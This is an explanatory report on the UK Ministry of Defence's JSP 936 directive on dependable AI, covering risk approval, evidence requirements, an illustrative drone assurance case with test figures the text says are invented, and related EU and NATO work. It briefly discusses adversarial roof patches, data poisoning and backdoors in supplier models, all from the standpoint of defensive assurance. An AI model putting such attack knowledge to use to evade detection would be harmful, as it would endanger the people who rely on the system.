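JSP 936 is an internal policy, not an Act of Parliament. Ministry staff have to meet requirements worded with "must", while "should" marks good practice that they apply as far as they can. Suppliers have to comply only where their contracts require it.

A project that cannot meet a requirement, even one worded as a "must", may adapt it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools don't exist yet, and asks teams that fall short to plan how they will comply.

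UK Ministry of Defence staff had an internal version of JSP 936 by May 2024, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The public edition is version 1.1, dated November 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed that version in April 2026 in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The ministry has promised to review the document at least every two years, so the next review is due by November 2026.

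That edition is only Part 1, the directive. Part 2, the guidance, includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk that was not public in July 2025, according to the *Supporting Resources* page of AI Knowledge Tree, a website created with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer supplement, the AI Practitioner's Handbook, whose legal and ethical content was unfinished when the firm wrote.

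### Who accepts the risk

Each major defence organisation, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). Each year, its board must also send a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant. When a system moves from development into service, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it.

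RAISOs make sure that procedures exist and that serious risks reach the right level, but they do not test or certify anything. Project leaders manage most risks locally. For large or risky projects, the directive recommends but does not require an ethics manager and an independent check.

Every use of AI gets a risk rating that combines likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who may approve it.

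| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |

AI that contributes to the use of weapons gets special attention, as do novel and contentious applications. Such projects go to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough.

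The rating can understate the risk when an enemy is able to defeat the safeguards. It measures residual risk, which the directive defines as the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". Suppose a team rates the danger of a drone missing a disguised vehicle as major, but lowers it to moderate because a second sensor checks the camera. The Army can then approve the drone without referring the decision higher. If an enemy can fool both sensors, the risk is still major and the decision should have gone higher. Risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate, so they should ask for proof that a safeguard works before they accept a lower rating.

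### What a project has to show at each stage

The table lists the main evidence the directive calls for. "Operating conditions" are those the developers designed the system for, such as daylight and a certain range of heights.

| Stage | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Steps to meet the ministry's ethical principles | Plans for data, tools and later monitoring |
| Requirements | An analysis of the hazards that AI introduces | Coverage of data faults in that analysis, and a way to demonstrate each requirement |
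| Data | Separate training, test and verification sets, with records of origin | Verification data that go beyond the operating conditions |
| Model | Enough information for others to judge the risk of using it | A list of assumptions, known errors and weaknesses, and measures of uncertainty that users understand |
| Verification and validation | Tests across the operating conditions, and safe behaviour outside them | Figures on how much of those conditions the tests cover |
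| Use | Monitoring of performance and surroundings | Expert checks on output that supports risky decisions |
| Updates | Tests of both old and new behaviour | No separate recommendation |

A separate team uses the verification data, much as American testers keep an independent set to themselves. Records of the data's origin must also give assurance that an adversary has not used the data to introduce vulnerabilities. A supplier that builds on third-party software must argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the result. The directive does not mention backdoors, but a buyer worried about them could use that rule to ask where the supplier's starting model came from.

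When AI replaces a person or an older system, a project may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. This argument is sensible for route planning but less convincing for a detector, because one disguise can fool every drone that carries the same model, even if the drones and the analysts they replace have equal average error rates.

### Is testing against attacks compulsory?

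JSP 936 requires projects to analyse attacks but lets them choose the tests. Security analyses must consider misleading inputs and poisoned data, and the directive recommends that they also cover supply chains and the development environment. Teams must put suitable protection in place and tell the risk owner about any remaining vulnerabilities. Assurance must also cover how the system behaves outside its operating conditions if it can reasonably be expected to leave them, for example because of enemy action.

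JSP 936 does not mention red teams, adversarial patches or any other specific test of a model under attack. A project could try to satisfy the rules with a written threat analysis and tests in fog. A strict risk owner could reply that nobody can demonstrate safe behaviour under attack without attacking the system, and the text supports that reading well. The rule is stricter for drones that the ministry buys from the civilian market. Teams must identify how military conditions differ from the original ones, especially the presence of adversaries, and test how far performance drops.

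The ministry's advisers go further than its directive, but their recommendations are only advisory. In AI Knowledge Tree's *Principles into Practice*, a discussion card on robustness recommends stress tests with degraded inputs and a fallback, such as a safe mode, if an adversary interferes. A companion card on security mentions adversarial attacks and recommends rigorous testing.

### An assurance case for a drone's camera

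An assurance case sets out what a system's owners claim about it, the evidence for each claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. JSP 936 recommends using such arguments and evidence to judge whether testing was sufficient, and it requires projects to include AI hazards in the wider safety cases the ministry already uses. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, likewise organises evidence, from the origin of training data to cybersecurity test reports, around explicit claims. It divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it while the system is in use.

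In this example, the overall claim is that an unarmed drone with an image detector is fit to report military vehicles on roads, in daylight, from heights of 60 to 120 metres. The test results below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector finds at least 90% of undisguised vehicles | It found 564 of 600 (94%) on separate test flights | The flights covered the approved heights, roads and seasons | Yes |
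| 2. Nobody tampered with the training data | Records show who held and labelled the images | Only vetted staff could change them | Only in part, because the supplier started from a public model |
| 3. The detector finds at least 80% of vehicles with any of ten roof patches | It found 180 of 200 (90%) | The red team knew the model fully, so the patches were a hard test | Yes, for those ten patches |
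| 4. No disguise that an enemy can make will hide a vehicle | The same 200 passes | None that works | No |
| 5. A missed vehicle will not by itself lead troops onto an unsafe road | Standing orders and exercise records | Units need a second source before they treat a road as clear | Yes, if the enemy cannot fool both sources in the same way |

If the passes are independent, the true detection rates behind claims 1 and 3 are probably at least 92% and 85%. To check their independence, a reviewer should ask how many vehicles and days the trials included.

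Claim 4 fails because the red team tested only disguises it had thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Another thousand flights with the same ten patches would strengthen claim 3 but not claim 4. Randomised smoothing can't support claim 4 either, because its mathematical guarantee covers only changes much smaller than those a roof patch makes. JSP 936 acknowledges that developers are unlikely to identify every input outside the intended design.

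The team should therefore delete claim 4, tell the risk owner why, and limit how people use the drone, so that they can treat a detection as a reason to look more closely but don't take an empty report as evidence that the road is clear. The case now depends mostly on claim 5, so the team has to test the second source as carefully as the first. If commanders need the drone alone to declare roads safe, the case fails, and the directive forbids the use of AI where gaps in assurance leave too much risk.

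Two competent reviewers could still disagree about whether ten patches are enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions about certifying autonomous machinery, identifies such disagreement as a problem. Ideally, all auditors would reach the same verdict, but objective criteria are hard to write, and several guidelines exist for structuring a case. The paper responds to critics that assurance cases are flexible and cheap because a team can concentrate on what contributes to safety.

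The same paper suggests that suppliers could protect trade secrets by dividing the case into modules and hiding the contents of their own. For the drone, that could hide the public model's history, where claim 2 is weakest.

### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency (EDA), which supports military cooperation among EU members, published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in May 2025. Volunteers from industry, universities and some defence ministries wrote it as "food for thought", and it places no obligation on member states, which do not include Britain. The EU's AI Act is binding but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same drone to farmers and armies may therefore have to follow the act for its civilian sales.

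The white paper lists 45 properties for assessing risk, including robustness and sovereignty. It defines robustness as keeping the intended level of performance "under any circumstances", which resembles claim 4 and is just as impossible to prove. JSP 936 defines it as responding appropriately to inputs outside the intended design. This definition is more useful to a tester because a drone can meet it by detecting that something is wrong and handing control to a person.

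The white paper describes six phases of testing: setting requirements, gathering data and training the model, controlled tests, field trials, improvement based on the results, and final validation. It also calls for engineers to verify a model twice, first on the development computers and then on the hardware that will run it. The stated aims of the six phases don't mention attacks, but one annex warns that attacks on AI are especially dangerous in military uses, and another suggests simulating them to measure robustness. A third annex lists software for such evaluations.

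The white paper addresses more openly than JSP 936 how little time war may leave for approving updates. In its example, an enemy covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and the detector on a fighter aircraft stops recognising them. Developers need to retrain the model before the next mission, but repeating the whole approval process could take too long. The working group concludes that engineers and certifying authorities have to develop a faster procedure, and recommends shifting towards more checking while systems are in use. JSP 936 requires tests after each update but sets no minimum, so a British project in the same position would have to decide for itself how much testing to do before the next mission.

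### NATO's certification standard

When the ministry published JSP 936 in November 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The ministry said the results would inform later editions of its rules. A shared standard could save allies from repeating each other's tests, but a certificate would be useful only if it listed the conditions and attacks the tests covered.

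NATO military leaders can also draw on practical, non-binding advice in the AI Handbook from the JAPCC, an air power centre in Germany. British projects must review the latest government and commercial standards and consider applying them even where they are optional, so NATO and civilian guidance can influence a British project.

### How far Britain applies its rules

The best public evidence is the UK Ministry of Defence's own *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first statements from its RAISOs and describes the work as being at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations had appointed a RAISO by October 2025, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority reported not yet using AI.

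All the statements named the shortage of qualified staff as the most significant problem. The shortage matters more than it would under a checklist because JSP 936 relies on people who can judge whether the evidence is good enough. The ministry says it is recruiting and training specialists, and that project teams and industry have welcomed its flexible approach. The Army adds that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic".

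These are organisations' accounts of themselves. The published summary gives no figures for systems assessed, delayed or withdrawn, and no results of tests under attack. It includes a promise to act on "the report's recommendations" but has no section listing them. The American audit of ten AI projects at least gave the number whose requirements did not match the department's principles.

Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, examined the directive's requirements one by one and found practical difficulties in applying them. They studied the text, not a sample of projects, so their paper is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of what teams do. The ministry itself acknowledges that its guidance on applying the policy to particular uses is unfinished, and says it will revise the policy as the technology changes.

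Procurement is the other main target of criticism. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made buying faster without necessarily dealing with what makes AI different. It recommends that the ministry become a more expert customer and redesign its contracts around how AI works. CETaS and CSEP's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, from two British research centres, finds obstacles to both the supply of and demand for assurance services.

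Asked in Parliament about testing and transparency requirements for private contracts, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, replied that JSP 936 already applies the same standards to bought-in AI as to the ministry's own. This describes the policy correctly but does not fully answer the criticism, because the directive only recommends that contracts consider access to data and algorithms, and the ministry's own organisations told it they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. Without the training data, the ministry would have to rely on backdoor detectors like those in the TrojAI programme.
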